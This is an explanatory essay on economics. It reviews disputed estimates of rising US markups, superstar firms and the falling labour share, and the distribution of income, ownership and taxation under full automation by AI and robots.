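De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) produced the best-known results in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, a study of listed US companies from 1955 to 2016. Their variable input was the cost of goods sold, an accounting item that covers the materials, energy and labour that go directly into a product. They estimated an elasticity for each broad sector and weighted each company by its sales. The average markup was 1.34 at its peak in the 1960s, 1.21 in 1980 and 1.61 in 2016. A constant elasticity of 0.85 produced a similar rise, so most of the rise came from a fall in the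 cost of goods sold relative to sales. In the example above, that cost would have to fall from 70 to 53 to raise the markup this much.

The median markup stayed flat, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About a third of the rise in the average came from companies raising their own markups, and most of the rest came from sales moving to companies whose markups were already high.

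A company with large fixed costs needs a high markup to cover them. Overhead rose from 15% to 21% of total costs over the period, but the average profit rate also rose, from about 1% of sales to 8%. De Loecker and colleagues concluded that markups had risen by more than overhead required. If a markup rises from 1.21 to 1.61 times marginal cost, the price still falls if marginal cost drops by more than a quarter.

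### Automation can look like market power

Suppose the company in the example automates part of its production. Its cost of goods sold falls from 70 to 53, and it spends the other 17 on machines, software and engineers, which its accounts record under other headings. Its price and total costs have not changed. Researchers who still assume an elasticity of 0.85 will calculate a markup of 1.60. But output now depends less on the remaining materials and labour, so their elasticity may have dropped to about 0.64, in which case the markup would still be 1.21.

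*Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an estimated markup as a residual, because any error in the data or in the assumed technology ends up in it. The review collects studies that changed one methodological choice at a time and kept the same data. The table shows three, by James Traina, by Mert Demirer, and by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Cody Tuttle.

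| Change to the method | US data | Average markup before the change | Average markup after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count overhead as a variable cost (Traina) | Listed companies, 1950–2016 | 1.19 to 1.45 | 1.15 to 1.17 |
| Allow technology to raise the productivity of labour in particular (Demirer) | Manufacturing, 1961–2018 | 1.30 to 1.50 | 1.25 to 1.30 |
| Estimate a separate technology for each narrow industry (Foster and colleagues) | Manufacturing plants, 1977–2012 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 0.99 |

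The third change matters because broad sectors group steel works with car plants, as if both used the same production process. Some changes do not remove the rise in markups. When De Loecker and colleagues treated overhead as a separate input in production, the average markup still rose from about 1 to 1.32.

The choice of input has an even larger effect. In theory, any freely adjustable input should give the same markup. Devesh Raval found that markups in US manufacturing almost doubled between 1970 and 2010 when he calculated them from labour, and fell by half when he calculated them from materials. Automation could explain the gap. So could employers' greater power to hold down pay, because a lower wage bill raises the markup calculated from labour just as a higher price does.

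### Sales are a poor stand-in for output

To estimate the output elasticity, researchers need to know how much a company produces, but its accounts give only sales. A company with market power has to lower its price to sell more. By the monopoly rule, it expands until an extra unit adds as much to cost as to revenue. In the example, 1% more inputs cost 0.70, so they raise revenue by 0.70%, although they raise output by 0.85%. Using 0.70 instead of 0.85 in the formula gives a markup of 0.70 × 100/70 = 1, and the result would be the same for any company, however much power it had over its price.

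Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*, concluded that a markup estimate contains no information about the true markup if it is based on how a firm's revenue, rather than its output, responds to an input. De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation*, replied that the usual statistical procedures don't in practice recover that revenue response exactly. They found that estimates from accounting data get the average level wrong but capture trends and differences between firms well. In a simulated economy with known markups, true and estimated markups had a correlation of 0.94. For French manufacturers, whose prices they could observe, estimates with and without price data had a correlation of 0.63, and their year-to-year changes had a correlation of 0.80.

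This is a good answer for firms that use similar technology, the condition De Ridder and colleagues set. Firms are least likely to meet that condition in an industry where some have automated and others haven't.

### Weights and missing companies

The average markup depends on how firms are weighted. In an economy with two firms, one might have costs of 50 and sales of 100, and the other costs of 100 and sales of 110. If marginal cost equals average cost, their markups are 2 and 1.1. The average is 1.53 when weighted by sales and 1.40 when weighted by costs. The cost-weighted average equals total sales divided by total costs (210/150), so it better measures how much buyers as a whole pay above cost. De Loecker and colleagues found a smaller rise in the average markup with cost weights than with sales weights. They preferred sales weights because these capture the movement of sales to firms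 with high markups.

The most damaging criticism concerns which companies the study included. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the study's code dropped every observation missing a figure for capital or overhead. The article had not mentioned this exclusion, which removed 27% of the data. US accounting rules do not require a separate overhead figure, and large companies such as Ford, Delta and UPS have not always reported one. Companies without the figure tend to have lower markups, and the gap has grown over time.

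With these companies included, the average still reaches about 1.6 in 2016, but almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance. The database counts the interest a lender earns as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as part of the cost of goods sold. The estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, therefore rose from 2.67 in 2011 to 21.3 in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rose only from a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. With cost weights, it hardly changed.

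De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025. According to their abstract, reproduced on the Japanese blog himaginary (2025) in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, the different result came from small drug companies that report costs but hardly any sales, which distorts the estimated elasticity for a whole sector. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire drug industry, and their results barely changed. They say the reply removed only the industry's low-markup companies and kept its high-markup ones.

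In the larger sample, as in the original, sales moved towards companies with high markups, and the highest markups rose, though by about half as much. But companies' own markups fell on average. The original study had found that they rose, and had treated this as a sign of growing power over prices.

Researchers who defend the larger increase cite evidence from several methods. Mastantuno (2024) found that US markups also rose under a simpler method based on cost accounting. Baker and Scott Morton argue that studies with very different methods, each with its own weaknesses, agree that market power has grown. By contrast, *Markups, Production Technology, and the Cost of Capital in Financial Markets* (Kim and Traina, 2025) found that average markups at US public companies were stable and close to competitive levels from 1970 to 2022, while the markup at the 99th percentile rose from 1.10 to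 1.25.

Profits provide a partial check on markup estimates. Corporate profits have grown as a share of US output since the 2000s, but much of the growth came from American companies' foreign earnings, while domestic profits were comparatively flat, according to Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, cited in ITIF's *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026). The average US markup has probably risen much less than in the headline estimates. There is stronger evidence that a small group of companies has pulled away from the rest.

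### Superstar firms

This widening gap may also explain why workers' share of income fell. If large firms pay workers 40% of the value they add, small firms pay 70%, and each group produces half the total, the overall labour share is 55%. If the large firms grow to 70% of the total, the labour share drops to 49%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays its workers.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) looks for this pattern in US census records from 1982 to 2012. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 38% to 43% in the average manufacturing industry and from about 15% to 30% in the average retail industry. The labour share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. Most of the fall came from sales moving to firms with low labour shares, and the typical firm's labour share changed much less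 than the overall share. De Loecker and colleagues also found that large, high-markup companies account for most of the decline.

One explanation for rising concentration and a falling labour share is that tougher competition has shifted sales to more efficient companies. If customers can compare prices more easily, a company with slightly lower costs wins far more of the market than it once did. The rival explanation is that leading companies have bought competitors or found ways to shut them out. Since either could produce both trends, researchers have to look at productivity, prices and investment to choose between them.

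Autor and colleagues found faster productivity growth in the industries that became more concentrated, which supports the efficiency explanation. The fall in companies' own markups in the larger sample also supports this explanation. Benkard and colleagues interpret this fall as a shift towards more capital-intensive technology or new markets with less competition.

*From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2020), by Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, found that US industries became more concentrated in the 1990s while price competition was tough and leading firms became more productive. After 2000, rising concentration came with higher prices, less investment and slower productivity growth. De Loecker and colleagues cite their related work with Simon Mongey, which attributes the rise in market power to both technology and changes in market structure and estimates that the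 net effect on welfare was negative.

National concentration figures can also mislead. When a supermarket chain opens a branch in a town with two shops, concentration may rise nationally while the town's residents have more choice. In *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that US concentration had risen nationally but fallen in local markets. The distinction between national and local concentration matters more for shops than for software, which people can buy from anywhere.

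A company can win its market by being efficient and keep it by other means, so both explanations may be true of the same company at different times.

### Why machines suit large firms

Automation can concentrate an industry even if no firm tries to exclude its rivals. Suppose a robot line costs 1 million a year to run, regardless of output, and saves 2 on each unit. The line is profitable only for a firm that sells more than 500,000 units a year, so a firm selling 1 million units installs it and a firm selling 400,000 does not.

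Before automation, both firms have a unit cost of 20 and charge 22. Automation cuts the large firm's unit cost to 18. If it lowers its price to 21 and its sales rise to 1.2 million, its profit after paying for the automated line rises from 2 million to 2.6 million. Its markup rises from 1.10 to 1.17 and its labour share falls. Buyers pay less, but a researcher who saw only the markup, concentration and the labour share might suspect a monopoly. The lower price is less secure if the small firm closes, because competition from that firm helped limit what the large firm could charge.

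*Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, by Hamid Firooz, Zheng Liu and Yajie Wang, models firms that can produce with workers alone or pay a fixed cost in each period to use robots as well. Large, productive firms automate first and then grow further. Sales become more concentrated than employment because robots do some of the work in the firms that expand. The same difference appears in US data. In the model, a modest subsidy for automation makes people better off overall because the gain in productivity outweighs the harm from higher markups.

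In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt robots. Within four years, adoption raised their output by 20% to 25%, cut labour's share of their costs by 5 to 7 percentage points and increased their employment by about 10%. Firms without robots lost many jobs.

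*Competing with Robots* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo, found that 598 of 55,390 French manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms made up about a fifth of the sector. Their rivals lost more workers than the adopters gained. Employment fell by 3.2% in an industry where adoption rose by 20 percentage points. Balmaceda (2025), in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, cites a Canadian study in which adopters also hired more people overall but employed fewer managers.

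Comparisons between firms exaggerate what a robot adds. If an adopter gains 5% in sales and its rival loses 5% to it, the gap is 10 percentage points even though the industry has not grown. The Spanish study adjusted for the fact that better firms choose robots, but its comparison firms were still losing customers to the adopters. Neither European study establishes whether buyers paid less.

The advantage of size depends on the fixed cost. If the robot line in the example cost 300,000 a year, the break-even point would drop to 150,000 units and the small firm would buy one too. AI services that charge by use could remove much of the fixed cost. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* describes how AI might lower barriers to entry and the minimum size at which a firm can compete, though it warns about unequal access to data and restrictions on models.

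Large firms have so far been quicker to adopt AI, robotics and other technologies. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, by Calvino, Costa and Haerle, found this across 15 OECD countries, and differences between sectors did not explain it. Skilled staff and earlier investment in computing also mattered, and a small firm can't obtain these just by paying a usage fee.

### How far the labour share has fallen

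Autor and Kausik report US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in which the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They also use a different series, starting in 1954, in which it fell by only about 0.1% a year up to 2019, or roughly 4 percentage points in all. The measured decline depends about as much on how the labour share is defined as on the starting date.

Self-employed people's income is one source of the disagreement. A café owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the café, and nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that owners earn the same hourly pay as employees. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in 2013 that about a third of the fall in the published US labour share came from this way of estimating owners' pay.

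A rise in housing's share of national income also lowers the labour share, even if nothing changes at employers. National income counts rents, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and hardly any of this goes to workers. If housing grows from 8% to 11% of national income and workers receive 65% of everything else, the labour share drops by about 2 points. Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that housing accounted for the long-run rise in capital's share, net of depreciation, across the largest rich economies. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton found that, without housing and self-employment, the labour share had fallen in the United States but been stable in most other rich countries. The fall in 26 of 30 OECD countries that Freeman cited is therefore weaker evidence that machines or monopolies were reducing workers' share everywhere.

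The measured labour share depends on how statisticians treat intellectual property. US statisticians used to count a company's spending on software and research as a running cost. They began to count software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised the earlier years to match. Suppose a company has value added of 100 under the old rules and pays 62 of it to its workers, including the programmers who write its software. If the software is worth 8, value added rises to 108 under the new rules. The extra 8 all counts as income for the owners, so the labour share falls from 62% to 57%. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, attributed the whole long-run decline in the US labour share to this change.

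The decline is still real, because the owners have a valuable asset that their workers made. But software goes out of date quickly. If the company needs 8 of new software each year just to replace the old, its owners are no richer than before, and the labour share after depreciation is still 62%.

Using updated data, Loukas Karabarbounis found in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024) that by 2022 labour's share of US income was at its lowest since the Great Depression. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share for businesses outside farming at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. This figure is not directly comparable with the 58.4% for 2019, because the labour share varies by several points depending on which part of the economy a series covers.

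The labour share can be used to check the markup estimates. If technology stays the same, a company's labour costs as a share of its sales are inversely proportional to its markup. An economy-wide rise in markups from 1.21 to 1.61 would therefore cut the labour share by a quarter, from 67.8% to about 51%. The actual fall by 2019 was a little over half as large. The markup estimates cover only listed companies, not the whole economy, but the gap is another reason to doubt the headline rise in markups.

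### Data centres and AI patents

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman expects AI to speed up the decline in the labour share. He argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. A data centre uses an enormous amount of capital and employs very few people, so the same money would create more work in a factory or an office building. This effect involves neither monopoly nor machines doing people's jobs. Krugman doubts that mass unemployment will follow, but expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages.

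Krugman's argument depends on how much of the money would otherwise have gone into those other buildings, and it is mainly about where investment goes during the boom. If data centres cut costs for the whole economy and markets stay competitive, Autor and Kausik's result, in which a falling labour share raised wages, could apply later even if Krugman is right about the next few years.

Krugman also argues that a falling labour share does more harm because a small group owns most of the capital. The extra income makes very rich people richer, which gives them more political power.

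In *Competition in the age of AI* (July 2026), the OECD used data on individual firms to look for a direct link between AI and market power, separating companies that use AI from those that develop it. Firms that adopted non-generative AI, such as software that forecasts demand, did not show significant increases in market power. Firms with AI patents had faster markup growth, especially in information and communication technology, where AI is part of what they sell. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated, and large companies often bought AI start-ups. The evidence on generative AI was only descriptive, but it suggested opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already had strong capabilities.

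The result for adopters is mildly reassuring. It is consistent with many firms being able to buy similar tools and competition passing the savings on to customers. But a statistically insignificant result does not rule out an effect, particularly while adopters are few and recent, and the finding may not carry over to generative AI.

The link between patents and rising markups has several possible explanations. Patents may raise markups by keeping rivals out, but rising markups also give companies more money for research. Demand may be growing quickly in the fields where companies file patents, which would raise both patenting and markups. Accounting could also produce the link, because a company that develops AI spends heavily on researchers and software, which its accounts usually record outside the cost of goods sold. If that spending replaces production costs, the standard formula shows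 a rising markup even when the company charges no more than before.

Researchers could better identify what raises markups by comparing companies that narrowly won an AI patent with companies whose similar applications narrowly failed. If the winners' markups then rose faster, the patent would be the likely reason. Researchers would still need data on prices and sales to tell whether the winners had held back output or cut their production costs.

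## Who owns, who buys and what stays scarce under full automation

In the United States, more than half of business income still goes to workers as pay. Under full automation, when machines can do every task at least as cheaply as people, that share could fall towards zero even if every firm sold at marginal cost. Ordinary people's living standards would then depend mostly on what they owned and on what governments taxed and paid out.

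### Why machines could take almost all income

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

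In the past, machines needed people to operate them. A third hammer adds little for a person with two hands, so extra capital lowers the income from each machine and raises wages. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own the oases. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. Robots that need no workers would stay useful no matter how many there were.

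The elasticity of substitution, which Allen put at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810, measures how easily machines can replace people. If it equals σ, and capital per worker grows x-fold, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of

x^(1 − 1/σ)

The table starts from an economy in which owners receive 40% of income and workers 60%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Owners' share after capital per worker grows 4-fold | Owners' share after it grows 100-fold |
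|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 57% | 87% |

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They expect the elasticity of substitution between the two to rise above one when AI and robots become good enough.

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, a hundredfold increase in capital raises output 21-fold. Workers receive 13% of that output, which is 4.6 times what they earned before. Pay is at greater risk when a machine can do a person's whole job, because no employer will then pay a worker more than the machine costs, and machines may keep getting cheaper.

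### Whether owners would end up with everything

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that the owners' share could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or capital that grows faster than the workforce indefinitely. But people add to capital only while a new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want for waiting.

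If the economy with an elasticity of 2 starts with capital worth three years' output, a new machine earns about 13% a year. The return falls as machines accumulate, though never below about 5%. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers require a 3% return, investment beyond replacement stops when the return on a new machine falls to 8%. By then the economy has nine times as much capital as at the start, and owners receive two thirds of income.

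Fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. If they lose 7% of their value a year instead of 5%, capital stops growing at about three times its starting level and owners receive 53%. Albrecht thinks the loss could reach 30% a year for advanced AI hardware, which would require very high returns indefinitely.

He calls a zero labour share a knife-edge case. That is fair if machines have to match people perfectly, but capital can grow without bound as long as its return stays above a threshold. If better technology doubled the output of every combination of machines and people in the example, the return would never fall below 10.7%. With the original threshold of 8%, capital would then grow without end and the labour share would approach zero.

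Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, study an economy that approaches full automation but never reaches it. They derive a condition for "capital dominance", in which all national income goes to the owners of capital. In their model, automating nearly every task does not by itself guarantee that outcome.

### A smaller share of a much larger output

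Suppose households outside the owning class receive 60% of an output of 100, and automation then raises output to 2,000 while cutting their share to 10%. They receive 200 instead of 60, so they can consume 3.3 times as much. A share of 3% would leave them as well off on average as before, but with no share they would get nothing, however cheap goods were.

Average income does not show how income is divided. Trammell and Patel report how listed shares were distributed among American households in 2023. The table shows what incomes would be if output rose twentyfold and all income went to shareholders in those proportions. The starting incomes approximate the American distribution.

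| Households | Share of listed stocks | Income before (total 100) | Income after (total 2,000) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 20 | 1,080 | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 27 | 780 | 29 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 40 | 120 | 3 times |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 13 | 20 | 1.5 times |

The poorest half gains on average, but the 42% of Americans who owned no shares in 2022 would receive nothing from this source. Many people own a home instead, but Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation because it is not used to make robots, computers or energy.

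Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have tended to grow faster than rich ones by importing machines that made their workers more productive. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have pointed out that this stops working when machines no longer need workers. Countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

People without income or savings can go short even in a perfectly competitive market. Suppose robot bakeries compete so hard that a loaf sells for its full cost of one cent. Someone with no wage, savings or benefits still cannot buy it. This person is excluded without artificial scarcity, because nobody has restricted the supply of bread. There is also no deadweight loss in the usual sense, because this person cannot pay even the marginal cost. Breaking up bakeries would not help, whereas competition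 among sellers of a song could make it free.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they could meet every material desire. But robots that could supply everyone might not be used to do so. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz responds to a similar faith in markets by arguing that even though prices would fall, people without capital would starve unless somebody gave them an income. He says a very small tax would be enough to do this. In one example, 3% of output would restore what households used to receive, so the difficulty would be getting those in power to collect the tax.

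### Whether owners need customers

Income that stops going to workers goes to someone else, who can spend it. This is a reply to the common objection that owners could not let workers lose their income because they would have nobody to sell to. Frase raised a version of that objection about the owners of replicator patterns.

Suppose workers receive 10 of an output of 100 and owners receive 90. If workers spend their 10, and owners spend 45 on themselves and invest 45 in new machines, everything sells. Production shifts towards what owners buy, so there are fewer cheap cars and family homes and more estates, rockets and data centres. An owner who makes only robots can sell them to an owner who makes only energy. The economy as a whole can therefore sell its output without poor customers, although a supermarket chain cannot.

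Sales can still collapse during the transition if income moves to people who spend less of it. If the owners in the example spend 45 but want to invest only 30, goods worth 15 go unsold. Firms then cut production, unless lower interest rates encourage investment or the government spends more. This could make the transition painful, but it does not guarantee that owners will eventually need mass consumption.

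*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) offers a better version of the objection. In its model, firms know that layoffs reduce sales, but they still automate too much because each firm bears only part of the loss.

Suppose seven equal firms pay each worker 100, and a machine can do the same job for 30. A dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the firms' product. Each dismissal saves the employer 70 but reduces the seven firms' combined sales by 35. The employer loses only 5 of those sales, so it gains 65, while the seven firms together gain 35.

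Installing machines also costs more as firms move on to less suitable tasks. The comparison below assumes that this cost rises steadily from zero for the first task to 100 for the last.

| | If the seven firms decided together | If each firm decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 35% | 65% |
| Gain in profit per original worker | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Fall in workers' total income | 25% | 46% |

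A monopolist would choose 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. In this model, splitting up a large firm makes excessive automation worse.

The size of the effect depends on who else spends money. The basic model assumes that owners buy none of the product. If they spent half their profits on it, each firm would automate 61% of its tasks, so the trap would shrink only a little. The model also covers only one industry, so it leaves out money that workers, owners or AI suppliers spend elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that this understates the problem, because layoffs also hurt other industries' sales. But the model also leaves out people whose incomes rise and who buy from those industries.

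The firms in the basic model also make and sell the same quantity however much they automate, so lower spending reduces only the price. The model therefore shows a fall in money incomes, which is a weaker result than a general collapse in consumption. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure understates what buyers gain when AI also raises output. They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs as a test, but say there have not yet been enough layoffs to run it.

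### Land, energy and other inputs that stay scarce

Even when competition drives the price of every machine-made good down to cost, some of that cost is rent on things that machines cannot reproduce. In Ricardo's account, landlords earned rent this way without a monopoly over corn. In a fully automated economy, owners of land, energy sources and minerals could do the same. Computing power belongs on this list only if an input such as electricity or sites for data centres stays limited, because people can build more chip factories.

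*Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) models a third input alongside capital and labour, whose supply responds little to demand. While this input is plentiful, the economy behaves as if capital and labour were the only inputs. When it becomes relatively scarce, it limits output and takes a rising share of income.

The outcome depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income. Suppose the supply of resources stays fixed while all other inputs, including machines, grow tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is 2, the resource share drops to under 2%. If it is 0.5, output rises 6.9-fold, the resource share rises to 34%, and the resource owners' income rises 48-fold. In the second case, a household whose income had tripled could afford far less land than before.

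Trammell and Patel expect the share to stay low for a long time because it shows few signs of rising, but they think it would approach 100% if people eventually filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. Korinek and Stiglitz warned in a 2017 paper of a Malthusian version of this future, in which machines outcompete people for scarce resources.

City land may change in value differently from land in general. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Much of the price of a city home is for the building and for being near other people. Solar farms could make pasture more valuable. City land could lose value if people no longer had to live near work, unless they still wanted to live near each other.

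### Status and human company

Some goods stay scarce because people want them for their rarity or because of who made them. Even if robots could copy a painting perfectly, there would still be only one original. Only one household can own the best house on a street, however many houses are built. Increasing production cannot make such goods available to everyone, and their prices may rise if top incomes rise enormously.

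Human work could become scarce in this way too. Thompson expects people to keep preferring human art, company and conversation, and to pay more for them when machine-made goods are commonplace. He points out that the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, and that people found new kinds of better-paid work.

If output rises from 100 to 2,000 and buyers spend just 3% of it on work they want only from people, workers receive 60, as much as total wages before the rise. Trammell and Patel's case for a vanishing labour share assumes that buyers will accept a machine-made substitute for nearly everything. Thompson questions that assumption, and nobody can yet measure what people would choose in an economy so different from today's.

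His example also shows how unevenly such income might be spread. A podcast is non-rival, so one popular host can serve millions of listeners and leave little income for other hosts. Nursing, teaching and live music need many more workers to serve the same number of people. Demand for human contact would therefore support more workers than demand for human-made recordings, if the people who wanted it could pay.

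### When the rent goes abroad

Poorer households also have little claim on AI profits if the owners live in another country. Athey and Scott Morton model this case with a foreign monopolist, but they do not track who gradually buys the importing country's capital.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods. Machines do half of the tasks at the start, and about 95% of routine work and 99% of cognitive work by the end. Anyone can reproduce the robots, so competition reduces the return on them. The AI model stays foreign-owned, and its owner charges a licence fee above cost. Wossnig sets this rent at a quarter of the value produced by cognitive work, or about an eighth of total output.

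The foreign owner saves part of the fee and buys shares in the importing country's firms. Over time, foreigners come to own about 70% of the country's capital. Wossnig also tries versions in which the rent rises as automation spreads, to a quarter of output or, in the most extreme case, nearly half. Foreigners then come to own nearly all of the capital.

The simulation assumes that AI rents rise as pricing power grows, so it does not show that they will. Wossnig calls the starting level illustrative and bases it partly on De Loecker and colleagues' disputed estimate of the rise in US markups. He also acknowledges that the rent depends on the market staying concentrated. If open-weight models nearly matched the best closed ones, the fee and the drift to foreign ownership would both be smaller.

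A tax on residents' wealth does not reach a foreign owner. Wossnig finds that ordinary corporate taxes and taxes on robots or computing power also largely miss the rent, since the licence fee leaves the country before it becomes taxable profit. A levy on AI revenue earned in the country does reach the rent, as does a tax on the fee when it crosses the border. The border tax in the simulation is 30%, more than tax treaties usually allow.

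### Taxes on land, capital and spending

A government needs much less revenue to prevent poverty than to limit inequality. In the twentyfold example, restoring households' old consumption takes 3% of output. If natural resources still earned 5% of income, a 60% tax on that rent would be enough. Land and mineral deposits cannot move abroad, and taxing them does not reduce their quantity. Trammell and Patel favour such taxes but point out that they can never raise more than the resource share of income. The taxes would leave most of the richest owners' income untouched.

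To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. Moving capital abroad would be easier under full automation, because a robot factory would not need a skilled workforce nearby. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year.

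Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers as long as wages still mattered. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they respond to the tax by saving less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. The result is fewer machines and lower wages.

The earlier example shows how large the effect could be. Capital there stops at nine times its starting level, output reaches 324 and workers earn 108. If the government takes half of all returns after depreciation, savers need 6% before tax to keep 3%, so capital stops at about twice its starting level. Output is then only 136, workers earn 70, and the tax raises 18. Even if workers receive all the revenue, they have 88 instead of 108.

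This result holds only in the long run and assumes that savers will not accept any drop in their return. If the rich kept saving anyway, for status or for their heirs, owners would bear more of the tax. The objection about wages also no longer applies once people stop earning wages. Taxing capital would still slow growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

A flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, avoids discouraging saving because it takes the same fraction whenever people spend. But ownership could still concentrate without limit, and people disagree about whether that is a problem. Mowshowitz does not mind others owning far more than he does if everyone lives well, but he thinks people are often right to fear great wealth because it turns into political power.

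Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances more heavily than other wealth. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing other wealth would. Mowshowitz replies that people in such an advanced economy might hardly ever die, leaving little to inherit.

None of these taxes directly solves the problem in the layoff model. A profit tax does not change the most profitable amount of automation, just as it does not change a monopolist's output, and neither does a universal basic income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task. In the seven-firm example, a tax of 30 per task would reduce automation from 65% to 35%. The government would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad. Bond and Kremens, who study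 the long run, favour a tax-funded basic income as the remedy for capital dominance.

### Public stakes and wider share ownership

A government can also hold shares on behalf of its citizens. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, in exchange for grants it had already awarded but not yet paid.

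Whether a stake adds to public income depends on how the government gets it. If the government pays the market price, it gains only if the shares later earn more than its borrowing costs. If it takes the shares without paying, the stake works like a permanent tax on profits, and investors may expect the government to do it again. In Wossnig's simulation, state ownership combined with a 15% income tax and a universal income ended in enormous debt, because the taxes were too low to cover the spending.

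A public stake also gives the government a reason to tolerate monopoly. In the earlier market with no production cost, a government with 10% of the monopolist's shares would collect 250 a year. A finance ministry might be reluctant to give that up, even though buyers would gain 3,750 from competition. Separating the fund from the competition authority would reduce this conflict of interest.

Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case, in which the state owns all capital and shares out the income equally. They think this would not require central planning, because AI managers could run competing firms and respond to prices. Large pools of capital might even earn higher returns. But whoever controlled the state would then control everyone's income, with no private owners to counterbalance them. They prefer to redistribute capital itself so that economic power stays widely spread.

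Freeman's idea that workers should own part of the machines that replace them is one way to do this. In the layoff model, worker ownership does little to slow automation. Even if the seven firms had to give workers all their profits, they would still automate 61% of tasks, because most of the lost sales would fall on other firms. Shares would replace some of workers' lost income, but shares in their own employer are poor insurance, since the firm may fail just when they lose their jobs.

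Ordinary investors also cannot buy into many of the fastest-growing companies because those companies are private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. They suggest making it easier for companies to list on the stock market and for small savers to pool their money. These changes would help people who have savings to invest, but people without savings would first need someone to give them shares.

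Giving everyone shares once might not be enough. Today a person who sells all their shares and spends the money can recover by working, but under full automation they and their heirs might never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore discuss limiting how fast people can spend their capital. A public fund that pays dividends but does not let anyone sell their stake would have the same effect.

Any of these forms of ownership is only as secure as the law behind it. Thompson finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI still under human control and subject to the property rules of 2025. Mowshowitz doubts that voters could keep enforcing redistribution once they had lost their economic and military importance. A small shareholder might then be no safer than someone who relied on a government payment, since both would need powerful people or machines to keep honouring their claims.
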